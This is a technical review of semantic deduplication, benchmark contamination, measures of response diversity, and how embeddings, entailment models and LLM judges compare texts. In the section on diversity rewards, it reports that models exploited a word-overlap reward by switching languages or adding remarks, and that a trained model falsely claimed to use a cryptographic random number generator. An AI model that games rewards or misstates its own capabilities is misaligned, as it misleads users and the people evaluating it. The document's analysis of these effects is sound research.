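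When the researchers altered a debate, they left the other side's text unchanged, so the opponent couldn't point out the distortion as it could in an actual debate. The experiment shows that rhetoric can influence judges when nobody objects to it, but not how much influence would remain after an objection or a quotation from cross-examination.

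## Finding duplicates in training data and counting distinct responses

A debate judge compares a few statements at a time, but people who assemble training data search millions or billions of items for repeated content and delete the repeats. A false merge therefore removes distinct content, while a false split only leaves a repeat in the data.

### Deleting near-duplicates with embeddings

Filters that compare characters or runs of words catch exact copies. They miss the same photograph with a different crop, or a sentence with some words replaced by synonyms. Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, compared embeddings instead. Their method has four steps:

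1. A pretrained model turns each item into an embedding.
2. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into clusters of nearby items. The researchers used 50,000 clusters for images and 11,000 for texts.
3. Within each cluster, a program computes the cosine similarity of every pair and treats pairs above a threshold as duplicates.
4. From each group of duplicates, the program keeps the item least similar to the centre of the cluster and deletes the others.

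The clusters exist only to save computation. Comparing all 440 million images in one dataset with each other would take about 1.9 × 10¹⁷ similarity computations, while comparing them only within clusters takes about 4.6 × 10¹². But the program never compares nearly identical items that fall into different clusters.

The table shows how much of this dataset, a filtered part of the LAION collection of web images, remained at different thresholds.

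| Cosine threshold | Images kept |
|---|---|
| 0.97 | 72% |
| 0.93 | 63% |
| 0.876 | 50% |
| 0.835 | 40% |
| 0.74 | 20% |

An image model trained on the 63% that remained at 0.93 classified images as accurately as one trained on the full dataset. With half the images, accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point and training took half the time. Some of the deleted images were plainly duplicates. One cluster contained about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag, and another had about 318,000 copies of an icon that reads "Image not found".

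At lower thresholds, the matches change from versions of one picture to different pictures of similar things, such as two golden retrievers in different parks. Abbas and colleagues call these pairs semantically redundant and distinguish them from semantic duplicates, but the program removes images from both kinds of pair. Stable accuracy therefore shows that a model can do without the deleted images, even though some of them may have had different content from every image that remained.

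The method is still in use. NVIDIA lists the same steps in the documentation for its data-processing tools, and *IronViT* (2026) applies them to images with a threshold of 0.85.

### Chains of similar items

A similarity threshold can link one item to a second and the second to a third without linking the first to the third, so a program needs a rule for whether to group all three. In *A Systematic Approach to Constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Salkić, Fichtl and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o extract business risks and opportunities from the public documents of five companies. They then embedded the short name of each item and linked two items if their similarity exceeded 0.85. They put all items connected by a chain of links in the same group, and GPT-4o wrote a single name and justification for each group.

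Suppose four risks have the names "export limits on chips", "export limits on chipmaking tools", "shortage of chipmaking tools" and "shortage of skilled toolmakers", and each scores 0.86 with the next. The program merges all four, although a trade restriction and a lack of trained staff are different risks. In a chain of $m$ links that all score exactly $t$, the similarity of the two ends can be as low as

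$$\cos(m \arccos t)$$

as long as the combined angle doesn't exceed 180°. With a threshold of 0.85, three links are enough to bring the minimum down to −0.09, which means that the two ends need have nothing in common. With a threshold of 0.95, it takes five links.

Salkić and colleagues also computed the share of each group's members with the same category label. A chain that crosses from trade policy into staffing would lower this share, but the program merged such groups anyway and kept all their labels.

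Deduplication can avoid chains because it doesn't require groups, only that every deleted item closely match one that remains. A program can guarantee this by going through the items in order and deleting an item only if it matches one already kept. In the example, it would keep the first risk, delete the second, keep the third and delete the fourth. The result still depends on the order of the items.

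### Where the thresholds come from

The two uses of 0.85 have little in common. *IronViT* compares photographs with an image encoder, while Salkić and colleagues compare short phrases with a small text encoder. Salkić and colleagues say they chose the number conservatively and did not formally test how sensitive their results are to it, though they note that such a test would take few resources. *Effective pruning of web-scale datasets based on complexity of concept clusters* (2024) sets the threshold by hand to reach a target size, keeping 63% of one dataset and 80% of another. Under that procedure, the amount of data the developer wants determines how much two items must differ to count as different.

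A similarity threshold that suits one encoder may not suit another. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested four text encoders on pairs of web documents with similarities between 0.90 and 1.00, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard. With one encoder, more than 40% of the pairs in the high-similarity bands weren't duplicates. Even with the best encoder, the false-merge rate was 37.5% in the 0.99 to 1.00 band, so raising the threshold further would not have solved the problem.

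They replaced the single threshold with a points system. Each match adds points to a document, 8 for a similarity of at least 0.99 and 7 for one between 0.98 and 0.99, and the program deletes the document only if its total exceeds 10. This lowered the rate of false merges in the top band to 28%. However, a document with only one match stays in the data no matter how close that match is, so the rule partly measures how many similar documents a document has.

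Some of the disagreement is about what should count as a duplicate. Li, Zhou and colleagues describe large families of pages built from one template, such as salary calculators for different US states or tax rates for different places, and call these pages semantically equivalent. Hundreds of thousands of such pages may well be redundant for a developer who wants a model to learn general English, but deleting them is a false merge if the model is meant to learn tax rates, because the page for Ohio gives a different answer from the page for Texas.

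### Test questions that reach the training data in other words

Developers also search training data for the questions in their benchmarks, because a model trained on a question may get it right without having the skill it is meant to test. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) write in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* that nearly all published procedures for this look for exact copies or shared runs of characters or words. They wanted to know how many test questions get past such filters in a different form.

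The researchers examined Olmo 3, a model whose training data are public. They embedded all the data from its later training stages and a 1% sample of the earlier web-scale data, about 260 gigabytes of text. They then computed the similarity between every question in two programming benchmarks and every item in five datasets, and took candidate duplicates from the most similar 0.1%. Gemini 3 Flash, as an LLM judge, examined up to 100 candidates per question from each dataset, and the larger Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the pairs Flash had accepted.

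The judges found at least one semantic duplicate for every question in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and for 75.9% of the questions in CodeForces, a set of contest problems. Checking only the closest match would have found duplicates for just 28.4% of the CodeForces questions. The table shows the share of duplicate pairs that various filters would have removed.

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
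|---|---|---|
| Shared run of 50 characters (GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Shared run of 13 words (GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All the filters tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These figures are low partly because Olmo 3's developers had already filtered the data, which probably removed many of the pairs that such filters can catch. On unfiltered data the filters would look better, but they would still miss the pairs found here.

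The filters can also miss exact copies. The researchers found at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The developers have since corrected this.

The judges labeled fewer than 1% of pairs as duplicates when the similarity was below about 0.35. The rate rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7 and reached 60% to 85% above 0.8. A threshold of 0.85 would therefore have missed many duplicates while accepting some pairs that weren't. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest 0.5 to 0.6 as a practical threshold, but that range applies to their encoder and definition of a duplicate.

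To check Gemini 3 Flash as a judge, the researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand. It identified at least 96% of the pairs that state the same task, but when the training item posed a more general problem than the test question, it missed 30.4% of the duplicates for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly labelled at most 5.5% of the pairs in any category of non-duplicates as duplicates.

Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that their figures are lower bounds, since the judge misses more than it wrongly accepts. That reasoning holds for the share of pairs that are duplicates, but not necessarily for the share of questions with at least one. The judge accepted 4.5% of unrelated MBPP pairs. If it examined 100 unrelated candidates for a question and its errors were independent, it would accept at least one of them with probability

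$$1 - 0.955^{100} \approx 0.99$$

Gemini 3 Pro's second check should remove many of the false alarms, and 40% of the sampled MBPP candidates counted as duplicates, far more than false alarms alone would produce. For CodeForces, the judge accepted none of the unrelated pairs in the hand-labelled set. The MBPP result is probably close to right, but the judge isn't accurate enough to support a claim about "every question".

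### What training on duplicates does to a score

To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half, trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original questions from both. They used only the 250 murder mysteries from MuSR, a set of reasoning problems written as long stories. A program had generated each mystery from a tree of facts, so a new story written from the same tree served as a semantic duplicate. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote alternative solutions for MBPP, and a model paraphrased the ZebraLogic puzzles. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers on the half with duplicates in training, followed by the percentage on the other half.

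| Extra training on | MuSR | MBPP | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.0 overall | 46.4 overall | 36.9 overall |
| Exact copies | 87.9 / 87.3 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 48.4 / 43.4 |
| Semantic duplicates | 85.8 / 86.2 | 55.1 / 53.6 | 39.2 / 36.2 |
| Near neighbours that aren't duplicates | 65.3 to 68.6 overall | 48.8 overall | 22.9 overall |

Training on semantic duplicates of MuSR questions raised accuracy as much as training on exact copies, and accuracy rose by about 20 points even on questions with no duplicate in the training data. Accuracy on the unseen half of MBPP rose by 7.2 points, but this could be chance, because the gain is about one and a half times the standard error of the difference if the two results are independent. Training on paraphrased ZebraLogic puzzles had little effect.

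The near neighbours were the items in Olmo 3's training data with the highest cosine similarity to the test questions, excluding duplicates. They produced no clear gain on any benchmark and lowered accuracy on ZebraLogic by 14 points. Spiesberger and colleagues infer that sharing a topic with the test questions isn't enough to improve accuracy. The evidence from MuSR is weaker, because the closest items had a similarity of only about 0.4 and none resembled a MuSR mystery. MBPP is a better test, since its near neighbours include many other short programming tasks.

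The researchers call a gain shallow if it extends to unseen questions from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. For MuSR, the related benchmark was another set of detective stories. Olmo 3's accuracy on it stayed at 28% to 30%. Random guessing would give about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to reveal any improvement. For MBPP, accuracy on a related set of programming tasks rose from 55.3% to 67.0%, so the gain isn't shallow by this definition.

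In a further experiment with a smaller dose of semantic duplicates, the researchers replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with four duplicates of each of the 125 mysteries in one half of the MuSR set. The table shows accuracy on the other half after ten passes through the data.

| Model | No duplicates | Exact copies | Semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 51.0 | 51.2 | 62.4 |
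| Qwen3-8B | 59.0 | 65.6 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3 | 75.0 | 74.7 |

All three models gained 10 to 11 points from semantic duplicates. For Olmo-3-7B, the gain appeared only late in training, and part of it came from the model without duplicates getting worse.

The researchers estimate that natural duplicates occur at a rate of four per 10,000 examples. They base this on MBPP, where 40% of the top 0.1% of matches were duplicates (0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0004). Across the roughly 350 million texts they searched, this rate implies about 140,000 duplicates of each question. An appendix instead mentions "tens to one hundred" per MBPP question. That number may cover only the candidates that the judges examined, but the gap is large enough to make the rate uncertain. MuSR itself had no natural duplicates in the data.

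On MuSR, accuracy rose equally on both halves of the benchmark, although the training stories duplicated mysteries from only one half. This suggests that the models learned how to solve this kind of mystery. On such a benchmark, training items can inflate scores on questions they don't duplicate, so even a perfect search for duplicates of each question wouldn't find all the items that inflate the score.

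### A relation that runs one way

Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a duplicate of a test question if learning to solve the item is enough to solve the question. In one of their pairs, the test question asks for a function that reports whether two lists share an element, and the training item asks for a list of all the shared elements. A model that can produce this list only has to check whether it is empty to solve the test question, so the item is a duplicate. The reverse doesn't hold, because knowing that the lists share an element isn't enough to list the shared elements.

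The judge is instructed to accept a training task that includes the test task and to reject one that covers only part of it, so the relation is not symmetric and therefore not an equivalence relation. Another model classified the training item as strictly more general in 22.6% of the MBPP duplicates and 8.0% of the CodeForces duplicates. The largest category in both benchmarks, at 42.9% and 63.2% respectively, is different problems that the same algorithm solves. Only 19.3% and 9.9% are paraphrases in the same language.

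A search for contamination needs to check sufficiency in only one direction, because it aims to find out whether the training data give the answer away. Using the same verdicts to sort questions into groups would cause errors. For example, listing the common elements is enough to solve the tasks of counting them and finding the smallest. Neither of those tasks is enough to solve the other, but a program that follows links would group all three together. Requiring sufficiency in both directions would prevent this, but it would also discard the more general items that make up over a fifth of the MBPP duplicates.

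In practice, the judges applied a looser standard than the definition. Under the prompt for the second check, a pair qualifies if the training item gives "significant algorithmic insight" needed for a major part of the test question. In one accepted pair, the test question is to find the largest surplus of zeros over ones in any stretch of a string of digits, and the training item is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. The same method solves both, but for the test question the solver must first think to replace each zero with 1 and each one with −1.

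The researchers recommend replacing similarity thresholds with a small, openly available model trained to recognise duplicates. The models they trained agreed with the LLM judge on 96.8% of held-out pairs for MBPP and 95.3% for CodeForces. Because the judge supplied the training labels, such a model may repeat the judge's mistakes.

### Counting how many different responses a model gives

When someone asks a model for ideas several times, they want different ones, so repetition is a fault. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) measures this repetition with 1,100 prompts that invite many answers, such as "Tell me a riddle" or "What's the best car to get in 2023?" Under its definition of functional equivalence, two responses are different if and only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character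 names count as the same.

This standard suits the purpose, but it doesn't guarantee an equivalence relation either. A user who has read "Try Fossil" may benefit from a second response that recommends the same shop and explains its returns policy, but a user who reads the longer response first gains nothing from the shorter one. Small differences can also add up. In a series of ten recipes, each can add little to the one before it even though the last is a different dish from the first.

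To automate the judgement, the researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of responses themselves. They trained a classifier on 1,000 of the pairs and tested it on the other 100, where it agreed with their labels 79% of the time. With only 100 test pairs, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 71% to 87%.

A program then groups the responses as in the procedure for semantic entropy, except that it uses this classifier and compares each new response with a randomly chosen member of each group instead of the first. If $c_i$ is the group of the $i$-th response, the score for $k$ responses is the number of groups:

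$$\mathrm{distinct}_k = \big|\{c_i : 1 \le i \le k\}\big|$$

A second score also takes account of quality. It assumes that a user asks for another response with probability $p = 0.8$ each time, and it gives no credit for repeats. Let $u_i$ be the quality of the $i$-th response on a scale from 1 to 10, and let $N$ contain the positions of the responses that start a new group. The score is then a weighted average in which repeats count as zero:

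$$\mathrm{utility}_k = \frac{\sum_{i \in N} u_i\, p^{\,i-1}}{1 + p + p^2 + \dots + p^{\,k-1}}$$

A model that gives the same perfect response ten times scores 2.24 out of 10.

### How classifier errors change the count

Classifying pairs with 79% accuracy can distort the count considerably. Suppose the classifier is wrong about 21% of equivalent pairs and 21% of different pairs, and that its errors are independent. If all ten responses are equivalent, a response starts a new group only when the classifier wrongly judges it different from every existing group, which has probability $0.21^g$ when there are $g$ groups. If all ten responses are different, the probability of a new group is $0.79^g$, since a single false merge puts the response into an existing group.

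Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, use the same classifier with a different grouping rule. They compare each response with every earlier one, and a response joins a group if it matches any member. The table shows the expected count for ten responses under both rules.

| True number of distinct responses | One random member per group | Every earlier response |
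|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 4.3 |

Errors in judging whether two responses mean the same thing raise low counts of distinct responses and lower high ones, so a very repetitive model and a very varied one look more alike than they are. The bias is stronger for high counts, because each additional group gives a new response another chance to be merged by mistake. Comparing a new response with every earlier one, instead of with one from each group, reduces false splits but increases false merges, so scores from the two rules aren't comparable.

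The real errors seem to be milder than in this example. In the original tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 distinct responses out of ten and Llama 3.2 1B averaged 6.74, both outside the range of 2.1 to 5.4. Either the classifier is more accurate on these models' responses, or its errors are concentrated in certain prompts. Researchers could correct the counts if they knew the separate rates of false merges and false splits, but they can't get those rates from the overall accuracy.

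### Rewarding a model for distinct responses

Training that rewards only quality tends to make responses more alike. In September 2025, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, added a reward for being different. For each prompt, the model writes eight responses, and a classifier judges every pair. The distinctness of a response is the share of the others that differ from it:

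$$\mathrm{Div}(y_i) = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{j \ne i} d(y_i, y_j)$$

where $d$ is 1 for a pair judged different and 0 for a pair judged the same. In the researchers' example, two of four jokes about programming rely on the double meaning of "bug". Each of these gets ⅔, and the other two jokes get 1. The reward is the quality score multiplied by the distinctness, which is first scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so a bad response gains little from being unusual.

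The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. The win rate is how often an LLM judge preferred the model's responses to GPT-4 Turbo's, corrected for length.

| Training | Win rate | Distinct responses out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| Quality only | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| Quality only, without dividing by the standard deviation | 52.6% | 2.28 |
| Quality × runs of four words found in no other response | 53.8% | 3.59 |
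| Quality × judged distinctness | 55.2% | 5.49 |

The last two methods also leave out the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the third row is the fair comparison. It shows that the distinctness reward accounts for nearly all the added variety but only 2.6 of the 6.5 points gained in quality.

The researchers' classifier is a retrained version of the NoveltyBench one that can read longer texts. It agreed with human annotators on 78% of the 100 held-out pairs, more often than GPT-4o and o1-mini, which were given a description of the task. The classifier had learned from 1,000 of the annotators' decisions and could pick up how different two responses had to be before the annotators considered them distinct, so the LLMs' lower agreement doesn't necessarily mean that they understand the responses less well. Li, Zhang and colleagues consider LLM judges too slow for this kind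 of training, which requires judging every pair of responses.

Rewarding unusual wording was easier to exploit. On competition maths, models trained with the four-word measure learned to switch languages or to add remarks after the final answer about how hard the problem was. They solved 22.5% of the problems on the first attempt, compared with 23.4% for models trained on quality alone and 26.9% for those trained with judged distinctness. The maths classifier looks for different solution strategies, so two solutions with the same final answer can count as distinct. The researchers built it by fine-tuning an embedding model on verdicts from Llama 3.3 70B, and it matched 89% of Llama's verdicts on held-out pairs. They didn't test embedding distance as a reward, so the results don't show whether it would resist exploitation better than word counts.

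A model can also exploit a learned classifier's errors. The reward and the NoveltyBench score rely on classifiers trained on the same 1,000 labelled pairs, so a model could raise its score through errors that both classifiers make. Some of the published examples suggest that models do this. Before training, Llama 3.3 70B picked 53 every time someone asked for a number between 1 and 100. Afterwards, four responses gave 53, 73, 67 and 53, each with a long explanation, and three of them said the number came from a cryptographic random number generator, which the model doesn't have. When asked to name one shop that sells leather wallets and give no reasoning, the trained model named Bellroy twice and gave different reasons each time. Li, Zhang and colleagues regard these two responses as meaningfully distinct, but a user who wanted only the name of a shop would learn nothing from the second.

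### Newer measurements of diversity

Most of the models in the original NoveltyBench tests date from 2024. In January 2026, Xu and Zhang tested four newer open models on the benchmark's 100 hand-written prompts, with 15 responses to each. They also had the models reason in other languages before answering in English. The table shows the number of groups as a percentage of the number of responses.

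| Model | Reasoning in English | Average over 14 other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.6% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 26.2% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.0% | 40.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 38.3% | 46.0% |

When the models reasoned in English, 15 responses fell into about four to six groups. The largest Qwen3 model gave the most varied responses of the three models, whereas Zhang, Diddee and colleagues had found that larger models in a family are often more repetitive. Reasoning in another language added about one group for each model and lowered an LLM judge's quality rating by 1 to 2.3 points out of 100. Mixing languages across the 15 responses increased variety further.

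Xu and Zhang also measured the average cosine similarity between responses. For Qwen3-8B, it fell only from 0.87 to 0.85 when the model reasoned in other languages, while the number of groups rose by a quarter. As in the voting experiments, a shared topic and format may have kept the embeddings close together.

These percentages can't be converted into scores out of ten for comparison with the older models, because Xu and Zhang used more samples, a lower temperature and the grouping rule that produces more false merges. The four models each have at most 32 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

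## How entailment models, embeddings and LLM judges compare

The accuracy figures given so far come from different pairs of texts, so they can't show which method is best. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of how models handle shortened language, applied twelve measures to the same pairs of outputs. The share of pairs classified as different in meaning ranged from roughly 41% to 88%, depending on the measure.

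### Four studies that use the same pairs for every method

For *Semantic-KG*, Wei, Morrell and colleagues (2025) built pairs of texts that they knew in advance to be similar or dissimilar. They started from knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as two things joined by a relation, such as "Henry VIII, child, Elizabeth I". GPT-4o turned small sets of connected facts into prose, and two texts written from the same set counted as similar. For a dissimilar pair, the researchers removed or replaced some of the things or relations in one set before GPT-4o wrote it out. They kept a text only if a model could recover exactly the facts it was written from. The graphs cover general knowledge, finance, biomedicine and interactions between species.

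The table shows F1 scores averaged over the four domains. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "similar" verdicts that are correct) and recall (the share of similar pairs that the method identifies). Half of the pairs are similar, so a method that labels every pair similar scores 0.67.

| Method | Relation removed | Relation replaced | Thing removed | Thing replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
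| Embeddings (text-embedding-3-large) | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Entailment model (DeBERTa) | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| LLM judge, GPT-4o | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| LLM judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

Embeddings did best when the second text left information out, but this doesn't show that they capture meaning better. The removals cut the number of facts by 60% or more, making the second text much shorter, and even simple word-overlap measures scored above 0.9 on many of these pairs. The researchers also tuned the embedding threshold on labelled pairs, while the LLM judges had only a prompt with instructions to reject texts that describe different concepts or relationships. Omitting a fact isn't clearly either, so the instructions may have caused some of the judges' errors.

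The results for replaced relations depend on the replacement. In finance and biomedicine, the researchers mostly swapped a relation for its opposite, such as "increases" for "decreases". The entailment model scored 0.95 and 0.93 on these pairs, while the embeddings scored 0.69 and 0.66. In the other two domains, the old and new relations could often both be true. For example, someone can be born and die in the same city. In those domains, the entailment model scored only 0.70 and 0.69, while the embeddings scored 0.88 and 0.75. The entailment model seems to be good at detecting contradictions but poor at detecting a different claim that is compatible with the original.

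*How Small Transformation Expose the Weakness of Semantic Similarity Measures* (Nikiema, Djiré and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 measures on 5,068 pairs of texts and programs. The texts were programming task descriptions that a program altered in a controlled way. The study didn't include an entailment model. The table shows mean similarity scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Synonyms | French translation | Negation | Antonyms | Unrelated text |
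|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM embeddings | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.46 |

MiniLM rated a sentence as closer to its negation than to a version with synonyms. The LLM judges clearly separated the negation from the synonym version. DeepSeek-V3 scored negated sentences below unrelated ones, which suggests that its scores range from contradiction to agreement, whereas embedding scores range from unrelated to related. GPT-4o's score of 0.72 for synonyms isn't necessarily too low, because automatic substitution can change the meaning of a technical sentence.

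Nikiema and colleagues conclude that much of the trouble with code embeddings comes from cosine similarity, and that Euclidean distance improves results by 24% to 66%. For embeddings of length 1, this can't be right, because

$$\lVert u - v \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u,v)$$

so both measures rank all pairs in the same order. The code embeddings weren't normalised in this way, but the improvement consists only of lower scores for different programs. With Euclidean distance, the score for programs whose behaviour had changed fell from 0.999 to 0.758, but the score for equivalent programs fell further, from 0.998 to 0.688. The measure still ranks the wrong pairs higher.

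Grading gives entailment models an easier task. Balamurali and Cheng (2025), in *Revisiting NLI*, collected 3,000 replies by five models to 600 questions, and three people judged whether each reply matched the reference answer. An entailment model then checked whether the question and reply together entail the question and reference. It agreed with the majority of the annotators on 83.6% of the replies, the same as GPT-4o. Adding a check for whether the reference appears word for word in the reply raised this to 84.5%. (The abstract gives 89.9%, which doesn't match the results table.)

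The entailment model's 0.9-point lead over GPT-4o could be chance, but even matching GPT-4o is notable for a far smaller model. The result is consistent with the failures Hoche and colleagues found when comparing short answers with long ones, because they required entailment in both directions. A grader needs it in only one, so a long reply can match a short reference. GPT-4o had to answer with a single digit, without reasoning first. Llama 3.1 8B did no better than chance under the same restriction.

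Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2026), in *IDEAlign*, compared 36 measures with experts on texts that have no reference answer. Teachers had commented on pupils' mathematical reasoning or given feedback on essays, and so had several language models. Experts saw three comments at a time and picked the one whose ideas differed most from the others, since people find such choices easier than giving a score. The researchers compared the experts' choices $p$ with a method's predicted probabilities $q$ using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap:

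$$H(p,q) = \sqrt{1 - \sum_x \sqrt{p(x)\,q(x)}}$$

| Method | Mathematical reasoning | Essay feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 0.650 | 0.493 |
| Embeddings (ada) | 0.650 | 0.482 |
| LLM judge, GPT-4.1 | 0.541 | 0.374 |

The judge did best, but the comparison is unfair to embeddings, which give only pairwise similarities. The formula used to convert these into probabilities rarely gives one comment a much higher probability than the others. If A and B have a similarity of 0.9 and both have 0.8 with C, the formula gives C a probability of 0.36. With similarities like these, an embedding method that picked the right comment every time would still score 0.63, barely better than assigning equal probabilities. Counting correct picks would be fairer. GPT-4.1 picked the experts' answer for 71% of the easy mathematics sets and 44% of the hard ones, compared with 33% for guessing.

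### Which changes in a text cause errors

Embeddings tend to merge texts that share most of their words but have opposite meanings, such as "Sort the list" and "Do not sort the list", while entailment models and LLM judges usually separate them. In *RFCLLM* (2026), a test of how well models understand network protocols, a cosine threshold of 0.6 merged "Connected" with "Disconnected", but an LLM judge did not. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) asked seven LLM judges to score the similarity of texts from 0 to 100. All seven penalised an inserted "not" more than a changed name or a swap of "and" and "or". But their average scores for a sentence and its negation ranged from 18 for GPT-4o to 52 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so a threshold chosen for one judge may not suit another.

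**Swapped roles.** "The nurse thanked the doctor" and "The doctor thanked the nurse" contain the same words. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) compared the internal representations of four older language models with people's judgements of similarity. People judged sentences similar when they matched on who did what to whom. The models' representations depended more on sentence structure, so they would tend to be similar for the two sentences about the nurse. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), by Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen, found that entailment models of the time often classified a swapped sentence as following from the original because the words overlapped.

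**Numbers and units.** "90 minutes" and "1.5 hours" are equal, but "90 mg" and "90 g" differ by a factor of a thousand. None of the four comparisons tests such changes separately. The voting experiments on maths suggest that embeddings may treat different numbers as the same, while string comparison treats equal quantities as different if they are written differently. A program that converts units is safer for comparing quantities than entailment models, embeddings or LLM judges.

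"All the patients recovered" entails "Some of the patients recovered", but not the reverse. An ideal entailment model run in both directions tells them apart, but a test of only whether the output entails the reference accepts "all" when the reference says "some". *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) measured how strongly the grades of seven LLM judges responded when an edit made a claim too strong. The response was 0.445 for a strengthened quantifier and 0.210 for a removed hedge, such as changing "may reduce" to "reduces". The judges were grading rather than deciding whether two texts meant the same thing, but the results suggest that they may treat a cautious claim and a confident one as equivalent.

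**Added true detail.** Mutual entailment treats "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different in meaning, as in the BSkyB example. *BALAR* (2026), which compares explanations of a puzzle, avoids such splits with the same relaxed rule that Farquhar and colleagues used for biographies. But the rule also accepts an explanation that omits something important. The results for removed relations in *Semantic-KG* suggest that ordinary LLM judges can make this error even when they aren't told to ignore omissions.

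**Names and aliases.** *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) gives the pair "The early Polish state" and "Poland", which share no words. An LLM judge can recognise that they name the same country if the question makes the period clear. The study's judge had 4 billion parameters, and its accuracy differed from a much larger judge's by 1.4% on average, mostly because the smaller judge rejected less obvious rewordings. Embeddings can also miss abbreviations. The cosine threshold in *RFCLLM* rejected a match between "Request token from AS" and a longer sentence that spelled out "Authorization Server". Replacing one name with another is easier to detect, and every method in the table for *Semantic-KG* scored about 0.9 on it.

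LLM judges can give two long texts a high similarity score even when one sentence has been negated. Aksoy and colleagues tested this with texts of 15 to 19 sentences. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99% of the pairs at 90 or above, while GPT-4o did so for only 16%. A high score is reasonable for measuring how much of the text changed, but it causes a false merge if the changed sentence is the one that matters. Most judges also gave higher scores when the sentences around the negated one were about an unrelated subject. Embeddings have trouble with long texts too. *From Small to Large* (2026) compared cosine similarities with an LLM judge's verdicts on medical questions. Accepted answers had a mean similarity of 0.70 to the reference, and rejected ones 0.28. When models tried to reconstruct a whole exam question, the means were much closer, at 0.57 and 0.43.

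Changes in style affect embeddings even when the content stays the same. Nam and colleagues rewrote two informal comments in a more formal style, which raised their similarity scores by 17% to 82%, depending on the encoder. The scores from two LLM judges changed by at most 5%. With only two comments, the size of the effect is uncertain. Entailment models have trouble with shortened sentences. On pairs constructed to mean the same thing, the entailment model in *CAVEWOMAN* wrongly judged 2.9% to differ in meaning when the shortening was light and 50% when it was heavy.

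### Whether an LLM judge's verdicts form a consistent relation

LLM judges satisfy reflexivity more easily than the other two properties of an equivalence relation. Aksoy and colleagues had the open model Gemma 4 compare texts with themselves, and when prompted for a score, the model gave 100 more than 99% of the time.

A fourth prompt, meant to be more objective, did much worse. It told Gemma to break each text into subject–relation–object triples, and a program counted the exact matches. Identical texts scored only 58 on average, because Gemma broke the same sentence up differently each time. For one sentence, it used "the half-built sloop" as a subject in one run and the ship's name, "Stork", in another.

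LLM judges can change their verdict when the two texts are swapped, though most tests of this ask which output is better, not whether the two mean the same. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reversed 1,120 pairs of answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% of them and Llama 3 8B on 76%. Newer judges do better but still depend on order. In *CodeHOI* (2026), which has models compare generated scenes of hands handling objects, reversing the order changed 11.7% to 20% of the preferences of four judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

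Verdicts on sameness may be more stable, since the judge doesn't have to choose between the texts. A user can make the result independent of order by asking in both orders and accepting a pair only if both verdicts are "same", but this rule is stricter. If a judge wrongly merges 10% of different pairs and wrongly splits 10% of matching pairs in each order, and its errors in the two orders are independent, the rule lowers false merges to 1% but raises false splits to 19%.

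**Rewording the prompt.** Aksoy and colleagues' original prompt described what each range of scores meant, and Gemma gave texts with a negated sentence an average score of 81. Without these descriptions, the average was 91. With a prompt based on an established similarity scale, which reserves the highest scores for equivalent texts, it was 64. Negation lowered scores more than any other change under all three prompts, so the ranking of changes is more reliable than the scores. Even with the stricter scale, Gemma placed 75% of the texts with a swapped "and" or "or" in the range for "completely equivalent" texts.

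Nikiema and colleagues found a similar shift with GPT-4o. Asking it to reason step by step raised its average score for synonyms and translations from 0.75 to 0.98, but also raised the average for negated, antonymous and shuffled texts from 0.25 to 0.40. With a threshold of 0.8, an equivalent pair with the average score would pass only under the step-by-step prompt.

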